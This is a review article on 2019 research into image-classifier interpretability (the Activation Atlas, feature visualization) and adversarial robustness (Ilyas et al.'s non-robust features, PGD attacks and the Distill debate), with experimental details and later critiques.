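# Interpretability and adversarial robustness research in 2019 and its relevance to AI safety

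## Background, and what the Activation Atlas showed inside an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that scores a picture against each label on a fixed list. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples, so nobody writes the rules they follow. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside these networks in terms people can understand. Researchers in adversarial robustness study why tiny, deliberate changes to a picture make a classifier fail, and how to prevent it. In 2019 the two fields overlapped in studying what image networks learn. This matters for safety because it is hard to check a system without understanding how it works. Some of the researchers were also thinking about future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that could match people across most intellectual work.

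### From pixels to class scores

This section concerns InceptionV1, the network that won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet contest. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and InceptionV1 assigns each picture to one of 1,000 classes, such as "snorkel" or "frying pan". Google's announcement, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019), describes about ten layers, each with hundreds of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds them up, and passes the total on if it is positive. Neurons in the first layer respond mostly to colour contrasts and edge-like stripes, according to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*. In later layers, a neuron may respond to a dog's ear. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which measures the evidence for that class. The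 softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

An activation vector is a list of numbers that measure how strongly each neuron in one layer responds. InceptionV1 applies the same neurons to every overlapping patch of a picture, so one picture produces hundreds of activation vectors at each layer, one per patch.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. The standard way to find one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

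$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on picture $x$ with correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that increases the loss. PGD moves each pixel a small step $\alpha$ in that direction. Then $\Pi$ moves the picture back inside the permitted set around the original, for instance all pictures in which no pixel differs by more than some small amount. After a few rounds, the picture still looks the same to a person, but the classifier gets it wrong.

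Adversarial training builds this attack into training. At each step, the trainer searches for the worst permitted change to a picture, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed version. This helps a good deal but doesn't solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained this way by Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against a strong PGD attack.

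### Two meanings of "feature", and four dates

The word "feature" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. Interpretability researchers use it for whatever a neuron, or a direction in the space of activation vectors, responds to. This is a learned feature, and it belongs to a particular network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function from inputs to real numbers, and they focus on whether its value correlates with the correct label. A feature that correlates with the label is predictive, and it can exist in the data even if no network has learned it. For example, the average brightness of a photograph would be a predictive feature if bright photographs were more often of beaches.

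Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced the Activation Atlas on 6 March 2019 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, published in Distill, an online journal of interactive articles. On 6 May, Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exploit patterns that are truly predictive but fragile. On 6 August, Distill published a set of critiques and replies, which Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) collected in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. On 1 November, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which explains why Olah, a co-author of the atlas paper, thought this kind of work could help make AGI safe.

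### Drawing what a network responds to

The atlas builds on an older technique, feature visualization. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a method that starts from random noise and a target, such as one neuron in a middle layer. The method computes how each pixel would have to change for the neuron to fire more strongly, changes the pixels a little that way, and repeats. This is very close to PGD, except that the goal is a strong response instead of a wrong answer, and the result doesn't have to stay close to an original photograph.

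Without constraints, the optimisation produces a picture full of high-frequency noise that excites the neuron very strongly but means nothing to a person. Olah and colleagues note that these patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples. To get a readable picture, they add constraints. A simple one is to shift, rotate or rescale the picture at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes can build up.

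Pictures of single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cats, foxes and cars. Carter and colleagues compare neurons to letters of the alphabet, which tell you less about English than the words made from them do. So they set out to draw all the combinations of neurons that actually occur when the network processes photographs, and to put them on a single map.

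The researchers fed one million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through the network. They kept the activation vector, perhaps 512 numbers long, of one random patch from each image, avoiding the edges. They then arranged the vectors using UMAP, an algorithm that lays out high-dimensional data on a flat plane while keeping near neighbours roughly near each other. They drew a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors in each cell, and made a feature visualization of each average. The atlas is a sheet of these small pictures, or icons, with similar activations close together.

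For the visualization step they changed the usual objective. Write $v$ for a cell's average vector and $h_{x,y}$ for the activation vector that the picture under construction produces at position $x,y$. The ordinary choice is to maximise the dot product $h_{x,y} \cdot v$. They maximised

$$\frac{(h_{x,y} \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h_{x,y}\| \cdot \|v\|)^{n}}$$

which is the dot product multiplied $n$ times by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The reason for the extra factor is that a dot product rewards sheer size. A vector twice as long as it should be, pointing 60 degrees off target, scores as well as a vector of the right length pointing exactly right. Multiplying once by the cosine halves the first score and leaves the second alone, so the optimisation has to get the direction right. The authors also found that rescaling the activation space to even out its stretched directions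 improved the pictures, and admitted that they did not fully understand why.

Each cell also has a label, the class it most supports. For that they needed attribution, an estimate of how much an activation vector contributes to a class $c$:

$$h_{x,y} \cdot \nabla_{h_{x,y}} \mathrm{logit}_c$$

An activation vector's attribution to a class is the sum, over all neurons, of each neuron's activation multiplied by the rate at which the class score, or logit, rises with that activation. If a neuron fires at 3 and each extra unit adds 0.2 to the "fireboat" logit, it contributes 0.6. A cell's attribution is the average over all the vectors in it. In mixed5b, the last layer before the output, the logits depend linearly on the activations, so the calculation is straightforward. Further back, it is only a linear approximation to a curved function, and in early layers the labels are close to arbitrary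 because a texture alone is weak evidence of what the picture contains.

### Fireboats, and a baseball in the sea

The atlas of a middle layer, mixed4c, is surprisingly orderly. Animal heads lie in one corner, with fur and the backs of four-legged animals below them, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which shades into beaches and open water. Other regions contain printed text, people and round fruit. Earlier layers hold mostly textures and simple patterns. In later layers, the icons are closer to the final classes, and some merge. Sand and water, for example, are separate in mixed4c but combined in mixed5b, where together they support the class "sandbar".

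The Activation Atlas illustrates such assembly with the class "fireboat". At mixed4d, three layers before mixed5b, the activations that support the class fall into separate clusters that look like windows, a crane and water. None of these is specific to fireboats, and the window cluster supports "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat". At this layer, the network separates the two classes largely by their surroundings, buildings for the streetcar and water for the boat. The authors say they cherry-picked these examples, but they still offer a claim about how the network reaches an answer, which an accuracy figure cannot provide.

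To find the network's mistakes, Carter and colleagues built a second kind of atlas that compares two classes. It places each icon from left to right according to which class it supports more. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", an icon on the scuba diver side showed something round, shiny and metallic, and its strongest attribution was to "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using its locomotive detectors for air tanks. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", an icon on the shark side looked like a baseball. They thought one detector responded to both the red stitching on a ball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

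Activation Atlas tested that reading by pasting a small picture of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, which changed the classifier's top label to "great white shark". With a bigger baseball, the top label became "baseball".

### What the patch test proves

To test the method beyond a single whale image, the researchers tried ten sample patches on 1,000 ImageNet training images for the class in question. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. This rose to about 1 in 2 when each patch was set to its most effective size and placed in the best of the four corners. As a control, the researchers pasted in patches of random noise to make sure that the effect did not come simply from covering part of the whale. Success rates varied widely between patches. OpenAI, whose researchers worked on the atlas with Google's, reports in *Introducing activation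 atlases* that adding noodles to the corner of a frying-pan picture changes its label to "wok" 45% of the time, while some other patches succeed up to 93% of the time.

The main strength of this test is that people made their predictions before seeing the results. They used the atlas to choose an object that doesn't belong in a picture of the sea, predicted which wrong label adding it would produce, and were right often enough to matter. They probably couldn't have done that if the atlas's icons didn't reflect how the model classifies images. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), a later paper on the same sort of attack, argues more generally that a person has to understand a model's mistake to exploit it by hand.

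It is less clear how much people must understand about the network to design such a patch. The noise control rules out the possibility that the patch worked merely by blocking part of the image, but the test didn't show how often other bright, round objects would have worked too. The patch's success also doesn't explain why it works. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that a machine-made pattern that looks meaningful to people may still affect the network through something hidden in it, and that only further tests can tell. This is less of a concern for a photograph of a baseball, though it too contains fine texture that people overlook. Casper and colleagues also built a method that searches for pasted-object attacks using natural images. If a search can find such attacks, a working patch alone doesn't prove understanding.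 The evidence in the atlas's favour is that people derived the patch from their interpretation of the network.

Activation Atlas tested only one model. Many class comparisons gave no usable patch, and some icons had no effect. Adversarial patches, which a computer optimises directly, worked far more reliably than the handmade ones, and the researchers expected that a more systematic search would also do better. The test therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that the atlas let people find some real confusions in InceptionV1 that they had not known to look for. Four years later, Casper and colleagues wrote that there were still comparatively few cases of interpretability tools finding previously unknown bugs. They planted 12 flaws in a network, tried seven existing methods of synthesising revealing images, including feature visualization, and found much room for improvement.

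### Where the map misleads

An atlas contains only activations sampled from the million images. If those images leave out a kind of picture, the atlas doesn't show how the network would respond to it, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know how a system will behave in unfamiliar conditions. The atlas also doesn't show how concepts combine. A few hundred neurons can activate in an enormous number of combinations, and the atlas shows ones that occurred in the sample, but not what they were made of or what new ones would do. Carter and colleagues add that two atlases cannot be compared, even for slightly different models, so a developer could not use them to check whether a change had improved a network.

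The map also changes with the projection algorithm and the grid, and a coarse grid can hide a learned feature by averaging it with others. "Activation Atlas" reports an attempt to group the vectors with standard clustering algorithms instead, which would have kept each average closer to activations the network really produces. The grid was preferred partly because the clustered pictures were "subjectively worse and less interpretable". Choosing a method partly for readability is reasonable for a tool, but it weakens the atlas as evidence that networks use recognisable concepts.

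*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different people recognise the same thing in an icon, which the 2019 paper did not measure. It used atlases of a newer type of network that classifies images of human tissue. Four pathologists labelled the icons, and the researchers scored their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The pathologists reached 0.82 for broad groups of cancer, 0.58 for types of tissue and only 0.11 for fine subclasses of cancer. They also disagreed more about real images of the classes that were muddled in the atlas, so the muddle is partly due to those classes being hard to tell apart. Even so, Gustav and colleagues warn against treating the icons as "faithful reconstructions of internal decision mechanisms".

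A harder problem is that feature visualizations may not reflect how a network processes natural images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified InceptionV1 so that its final-layer neurons behaved almost normally on photographs but produced arbitrary visualizations, such as the Mona Lisa. They added a small classifier that detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualization in progress and switches the circuit accordingly. Accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Such tampering requires access to the model, and they concede that it may rarely be plausible. More troublingly, they also found that in unmodified networks, visualizations pass through the layers along largely different paths from natural images, so a picture that excites the "cat" neuron may do so in a way that no cat does. Atlas icons are somewhat protected because their targets are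 averages of activations from real photographs. But the icons are produced by the same kind of optimisation, and an average of many vectors need not match any single vector that the network produces.

Researchers constrain the optimisation to make the icons readable. Without constraints, it yields noise that strongly excites the neurons but means nothing to people. Two months after the atlas appeared, Ilyas and colleagues objected that explanations which impose such constraints "actually hide features" that standard models find predictive.

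## The case that adversarial examples come from useful patterns people cannot see

That objection depends on a claim by Ilyas and colleagues about why adversarial examples exist. They argue that the classifier has found faint patterns that really do predict the label, and that the attacker changes those patterns. They were responding to a tendency to treat adversarial examples as accidents, in which the classifier has learned the right things but pockets of error remain close to almost every picture.

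### Accidents of high dimension, or of too little data

The accident view has serious mathematical support. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. A network had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. PGD still found misclassified points on the inner sphere, on average only 0.18 away from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

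They also proved that any classifier with a small error rate on this task has the same problem. If it gets a fraction $p$ of the inner sphere right, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $p$ of the area to its left. For 99% accuracy, this distance is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and about 0.01 in 50,000 dimensions, which is fewer dimensions than an ordinary colour photograph has. This follows from concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. As *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) explains, almost every point on a high-dimensional sphere is close to any set that isn't too small, and the set of errors can be such a set.

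Others blamed a shortage of data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) describes a simple model in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes many more, and the number grows with the dimension of the data. On both accounts, the attacker exploits gaps in what the classifier has learned, so a better classifier should have fewer gaps.

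Ilyas and colleagues replied that geometry cannot be the whole explanation, because people can train reasonably robust classifiers on ordinary image datasets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise concludes that concentration of measure probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Ilyas and colleagues disagreed less with the data argument, since they too expected robust training to need more examples. But if adversarial changes only exploited gaps in a classifier's knowledge, a new classifier could learn nothing about real pictures from them, so the team's main experiments tested whether one could.

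### What makes a feature useful but fragile

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for a task with two classes, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. They rescale each feature's value $f(x)$ on a picture $x$ to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, or predictive, if for some $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures and their labels. The product is positive whenever the feature and the label have the same sign, so a positive average means that the feature helps. A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still helps after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every picture:

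$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

with $\gamma > 0$. A useful, non-robust feature meets the condition for usefulness, with $\rho$ clearly above zero, but its average under attack is negative. The attacker has made it point to the wrong class.

Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting the labels of images that no attacker has altered. It therefore favors a faint texture as much as a tail or a pair of ears if they predict the label equally well.

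For features that are weighted sums of pixels, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the average under attack exactly. Let $a$ be the list of weights and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ the standard deviation of the weighted sum across pictures, so that $f(x) = a^\top x / \|a\|_\Sigma$. Then, for an attack of size $\epsilon$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

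The number $\|a\|_*$ is the most that an attack of size 1 can change the weighted sum. If attack size is measured as ordinary straight-line distance, this number is the length of $a$.

Suppose the task is to tell cats ($+1$) from dogs ($-1$), with equally many of each, using two measurements of each picture. One measurement is a broad contrast, with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.6 with the label. The other is a faint texture, with a standard deviation of 0.1 but a correlation of 0.8. If each feature is one measurement with weight 1, the norm ratio is $1/2 = 0.5$ for the contrast and $1/0.1 = 10$ for the texture.

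| Attack size $\epsilon$ | Contrast: $0.6 - 0.5\epsilon$ | Texture: $0.8 - 10\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.575 | 0.30 |
| 0.08 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | −0.20 |

Without an attacker, texture distinguishes cats from dogs better than contrast does. An attack of size 0.08 makes texture useless, and one of size 0.10 makes it misleading, while contrast hardly changes. The average cat has a texture value of 0.08 and the average dog −0.08, so a shift of 0.10 moves the average cat to −0.02, on the dogs' side of zero.

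Goh looked for useful, non-robust features in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. None of the main directions in which the pictures vary was such a feature on its own, because the finer patterns were both less robust and less useful. But combining many weak, non-robust patterns produced a useful, non-robust feature.

### Four altered versions of CIFAR-10

Nobody can list the features a large network uses, so Ilyas and colleagues tested their idea by changing the training pictures. They made four altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, trained a new network on each in the ordinary way, and tested each network on the original test pictures.

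In the "robustified" set, they wanted only robust features to predict the label. They took a network that had been through adversarial training and used the activations in its second-to-last layer, which feed directly into the decision, as a stand-in for the robust features. For each training picture $x$, they picked another training picture at random and changed it over 1,000 steps until its activation vector nearly matched that of $x$:

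$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

where $g$ gives the activation vector and $x_r$ is the picture under construction. The finished picture received the label of $x$. The features that the robust network used therefore still predicted the label. Anything else in the picture came from the random starting picture, which had no connection with the label.

The non-robust control repeated these steps with an ordinarily trained network in place of the robust one. If the procedure itself made networks robust, networks trained on the control's pictures would be robust too. These pictures tend to look like the random ones they started from, so many of the labels seem wrong to a person.

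The researchers built the other two sets from adversarial examples. For each picture they chose a target class, used PGD to alter the picture so that an ordinary network would assign it to that class, and then relabelled it to match. In the random-label set, they drew the target at random. In the fixed-label set, the target was always the next class in CIFAR-10's list, so they labelled every cat "deer" and every deer "dog". They limited the changes to an L2 size of 0.5. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. People can barely see changes this small.

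The table gives accuracy on the original test pictures. For the robustified set and its control, it also gives accuracy under attacks of two L2 sizes. The first two rows are networks trained on the original pictures, for comparison.

| Training pictures | No attack | Attack size 0.25 | Attack size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
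| Robustified | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust control | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, random labels | 63.3% | – | – |
| Adversarial, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | – | – |

A network trained normally on the robustified pictures classified about 48% of pictures correctly under the smaller attack, compared with 4.5% for one trained on the original pictures. Its accuracy held up against much longer attacks, of up to 2,500 steps. So the vulnerability of ordinary networks depends partly on the data, not just on how people build and train them. The new network was still far less robust than an adversarially trained one. Part of the gap arises because robustified pictures differ from real ones. On robustified pictures it had not seen before, the network reached 62% under the same attack.

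The results were the same when the researchers trained a network with a different architecture on the altered pictures, which is evidence against the idea that the pictures simply carry a hidden copy of the original network's weights. A bigger gap in the argument is that the robustified set shows only that removing something from the pictures makes networks more robust, not that what was removed helped networks classify real pictures. The researchers made the two sets with adversarial labels to show that it did.

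### Why the fixed wrong labels are the stronger evidence

A person would learn nothing useful from the random-label set, where a picture of a cat is as likely to be labeled "truck" as "cat". Yet the network that learned from it classified 63.3% of real test pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

Random labels don't fully rule out learning from visible features, though. When PGD pushes a picture towards "truck", it may also make the visible, robust features very slightly more like those of a truck. No other visible feature predicts the label in this set, so a network might learn from that slight change. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that this could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of a network's 88% accuracy on a random-label set.

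The fixed-label set rules out the possibility that the network learned from visible features. Everything that looks like a cat in this set is labelled "deer", so a network that learned from visible shapes would label real cats "deer" and score close to zero on the real test set. The pictures labelled "cat" are all birds with a faint pattern added. To recognise real cats, the network had to learn that the faint pattern meant "cat", and the pattern also had to be present in real photographs of cats.

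Ilyas and colleagues checked which kind of feature the network had relied on more by testing it against the shifted labels, where a cat counts as a "deer". Its answers matched the shifted labels on 16.2% of the test pictures and the true labels on 43.7%, so it had relied more on the fragile patterns even though it could also have learned from the visible features. They then rebuilt the fixed-label set, using a robust network to make the adversarial changes. A network trained on the rebuilt set gave the true label for only 5.8% of the test pictures and the shifted label for 65.5%. The original set's success therefore depended on the fragile patterns that an ordinary network uses.

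Two further tests make it unlikely that the result was a quirk of CIFAR-10. The fixed-label network scored 44% on a separate test set that other researchers had collected for the same ten classes. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, a fixed-label network scored 64.4% and a random-label network scored 87.9%.

The fixed-label result also excludes the less interesting possibility, allowed by the definitions, that a feature is non-robust simply because it mixes a robust, useful signal with fragile noise. An attack on such a mixture would change only the noise, and the new network would again learn that cats are deer.

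This is strong evidence that some adversarial changes carry real information about the classes. It is weaker evidence about how much an ordinary network relies on such patterns, because 43.7% is far below 95.3% and the training labels were deliberately misleading. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can have other causes, and the discussion in Distill addressed this three months later.

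### Why one attack can fool many networks

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one network also fools another, even if the two have different architectures and learned from different samples of pictures. This would be surprising if each network had its own accidental errors, but it makes sense if both have learned the same fragile patterns from the same kind of data.

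To test this explanation, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-label set made with ResNet-50, a common image network. They also trained an ordinary version of each architecture and measured how often adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures that learned more from the fixed-label set were also easier to fool. The pattern held even when an attack counted as successful only if it produced the exact wrong answer the attacker wanted. The test covered only five architectures, but its results could have contradicted the explanation.

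The researchers also proved how such vulnerability arises in a simple mathematical model. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of points, and the two clouds have the same shape but different centres. The best classifier treats a step in a narrow direction of the cloud as a big difference, because members of one class rarely differ in that direction. The attacker's budget, however, counts a step of a given length the same in every direction, and the mismatch makes the classifier vulnerable. If $\sigma_i$ is the variance in direction $i$ and $C$ is the price the attacker pays for larger changes, the attack raises the loss by

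$$\sum_i \left[\left(1 + \frac{1}{C\sigma_i - 1}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

With $C = 2$, the damage is 6 when two directions each have variance 1. It rises to about 36 when the variances are 1.4 and 0.6, which have the same sum, and nearly all of it comes from the narrow direction. For a fixed total variance, the damage is smallest when the cloud is perfectly round. Adversarial training doesn't move the learned centres, but it makes the learned cloud rounder as the attack size grows. The classifier then relies less on the narrow directions, even though they help it classify ordinary pictures.

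### What this means for explanations

If networks use patterns that people cannot see, an explanation that contains only recognisable things omits those patterns. For this reason, Ilyas and colleagues objected to the constraints, or priors, that make visualizations readable, citing *Feature Visualization* as an example. They argued that explanations that are both readable and faithful "cannot be pursued independently from the training of the models themselves".

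The earlier paper *Feature Visualization* describes the high-frequency noise that priors remove as a kind of cheating, which excites neurons in ways that don't occur in real life. It suggests that the noise comes partly from the way networks skip or pool pixels between layers. Removing the noise would lose nothing if that were the full explanation, but the fixed-label experiment shows that some patterns that look like noise to people do occur in real photographs and help to classify them. The experiment doesn't show this for all such noise, because its adversarial changes were tiny, whereas feature visualization can move a picture arbitrarily far from any photograph. A person also can't tell by looking which of the discarded patterns were useful.

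There is also direct evidence that training affects how readable a network is. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran feature visualization without priors. The results mostly looked meaningless for ordinary networks, but adversarially trained networks produced recognisable patterns, which were the same whichever picture the optimisation started from. The real photographs that activated a neuron most strongly also contained its pattern, so the pattern was not just a product of the method.

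This approach builds the human assumptions into the network's training, so the explanation can then describe the network as it is. But adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, by about 4.5 percentage points in the CIFAR-10 results above. It also produces a different network, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an ordinary network already in use.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* studies such a network, InceptionV1. The atlas's icons depend on the same priors, so the criticism applies to them. Two cells could have icons that look alike but differ in a fragile pattern that affects the classification. The criticism applies less to the rest of the atlas. The activation vectors come from real photographs, so they include the network's response to any faint patterns. The researchers computed the attribution labels from these vectors without any priors, so a cell's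 label could reflect the influence of a pattern that its icon leaves out.

The patch tests, which don't depend on the priors either, showed that visible objects do affect InceptionV1's outputs. This is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which networks use both robust and fragile features. The icons can therefore be accurate but incomplete, so someone who finds only sensible concepts in an atlas cannot conclude that the network uses nothing else.

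## Whether adversarial examples are also bugs: the Distill discussion and later tests

In August 2019, Distill published six comments on the claims of Ilyas and colleagues, with the team's replies. Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but they wrote their own code for the wrong-label experiments and found that the experiments worked. Engstrom and colleagues report that no attempt to reproduce a result failed. The dispute was therefore mostly about what the results meant, particularly whether some adversarial examples are plain defects with no useful pattern behind them.

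### Attacks that fool only one network

When PGD turns a dog into a "plane", it may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for attacks that avoid such changes. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10, with the same architecture as the target but different random starting weights, and replaced the usual objective with

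$$L(f, x, y_{\text{targ}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\,[L(f_i, x, y)]$$

Here $f$ is the network under attack, the $f_i$ are the ten others, $y$ is the correct label and $y_{\text{targ}}$ is the wrong one. Lowering the first term pushes $f$ towards $y_{\text{targ}}$, while lowering the second keeps the other ten networks on $y$.

Nakkiran then checked whether the attacks fooled a network outside the ten, and used them to rebuild the fixed-label set. The table gives results for two limits. The L-infinity limit caps the change to any single pixel, here at 8/255 of the full range. The L2 limit was 2.5, five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used.

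| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a new network | Trained on the attacks: matches true labels | Trained on the attacks: matches shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attacks almost always fooled the target network and almost never fooled other networks. A network trained on the attacked images with their target labels learned to call cats "deer", as a person would if given those labels. So nearly every image has adversarial examples close by that exploit a quirk of one network. These results don't show how much an ordinary PGD attack relies on such quirks, because the second term in the loss for Nakkiran's attack can also strengthen the evidence for the original class.

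Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile pattern to find. The pictures are all black or all white, with faint noise on every pixel, and one in ten has the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data. It probably became fragile because memorising a stray "black" label among white pictures forces the network's output to change steeply over a tiny distance.

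Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. Their thesis was that fixing the bugs won't end the problem, which holds if some attacks exploit useful patterns. They welcomed the black-and-white squares as a demonstration of what overfitting can do. They also added Nakkiran's attacks to their earlier comparison of architectures, and the new point fell on the same trend line. When attacks don't transfer, a new network trained on them also learns nothing about real pictures.

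This reply is logically sound, but the team was partly responsible for the misunderstanding. Ilyas and colleagues chose the title, and they wrote in their abstract that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to the presence of non-robust features". They acknowledged Nakkiran's counterexamples in a footnote in a later version.

The team's reply stressed that their fixed-label network had preferred the fragile patterns to the visible ones, but that preference depends on the attack. In Nakkiran's L-infinity replication with ordinary PGD, the network preferred the visible patterns, with 23.7% of its answers matching the true labels and 40.4% matching the shifted ones. The 23.7% is still more than twice what guessing would give, so the replication also supports the existence of useful fragile patterns.

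### Leakage, and a definition that admits too much

Goh's figure of 23.5% for leakage in the random-label set came from a classifier that could use only robust features. Goh took ten features, one per class, from a robust linear classifier, because one can calculate exactly how much damage an attack of a given size can do to such a classifier. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on each altered set, using only these ten features, and tested it on real CIFAR-10 pictures. After training on the fixed-label set, it scored only 6.8%.

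Goh compared the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%. That seems to be the wrong comparison, since Ilyas and colleagues reported 87.9% for their nine-class version of ImageNet and 63.3% for CIFAR-10. With the CIFAR-10 figure, leaked robust features could account for more than a third of the accuracy rather than about a quarter. But guessing already gives 10%, so the leaked features add only about 13 of the 53 points above chance. Both calculations give a minimum, because a deep network might pick up leaked features that a linear model misses.

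On the fixed-label set, 6.8% is worse than guessing, as expected if the visible features point to the wrong class. Goh concluded that fragile patterns plausibly drive most of the accuracy on this set. The team replied that they had built it because they were worried about leakage. The two sides ended up in agreement, and the random-label result is now weaker evidence than the fixed-label result.

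The objections to the definition of a useful, non-robust feature are harder to dismiss. Goh showed that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and fragile noise meets the definition. For example, suppose a broad contrast that separates cats from dogs has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, and a meaningless speckle has a standard deviation of 0.1. A blend of 0.8 times the rescaled contrast plus 0.6 times the rescaled speckle has a correlation of $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ with the label. An attack of size 0.1 lowers that by about 0.60, to −0.12. The blend therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although everything useful in it comes from the contrast.

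Nakkiran went further and called the definition "vacuous". We can make any robust feature non-robust by changing its value only on images that never occur in the data but lie very close to ones that do. The new feature predicts the label exactly as well as the old one, but an attacker can make it fail with a tiny change to the image. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under this definition, so we learn nothing about a dataset from their presence.

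Engstrom and colleagues conceded to Goh that the definition is too loose, and said they had wanted a framework that would predict their experiments. They added that the fixed-label experiment rules out such mixtures even though the definition allows them. That is a fair defence of the experiments, but it means the claim has to be about which patterns networks learn from the data, and nobody in the discussion had a precise definition of those patterns.

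### Is this just distribution shift, or copying?

Two other commenters, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks, accepted the main idea but considered it a special case. In Engstrom and colleagues' summary, the two argue that models fail because they rely on superficial correlations, which researchers who study distribution shift already believed. Distribution shift occurs when a model is given data unlike its training data, and an adversarial example is the worst case of it. Gilmer and Hendrycks pointed to networks given only the finest detail in each picture. The filtered pictures look plain grey to a person, yet the networks classified 50% of ImageNet correctly across 1,000 classes. No attacker was involved, so this is independent evidence that useful patterns invisible to people exist.

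They also warned that adversarial training can do harm. It made networks less sensitive to changes in fine detail but more sensitive to broad, smooth ones, and accuracy on foggy pictures fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. They thought such networks were biased towards different superficial patterns rather than truly robust. The team agreed that tiny pixel changes are a small part of what models should withstand, but disputed that the idea was already common, because most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that would disappear as models improved.

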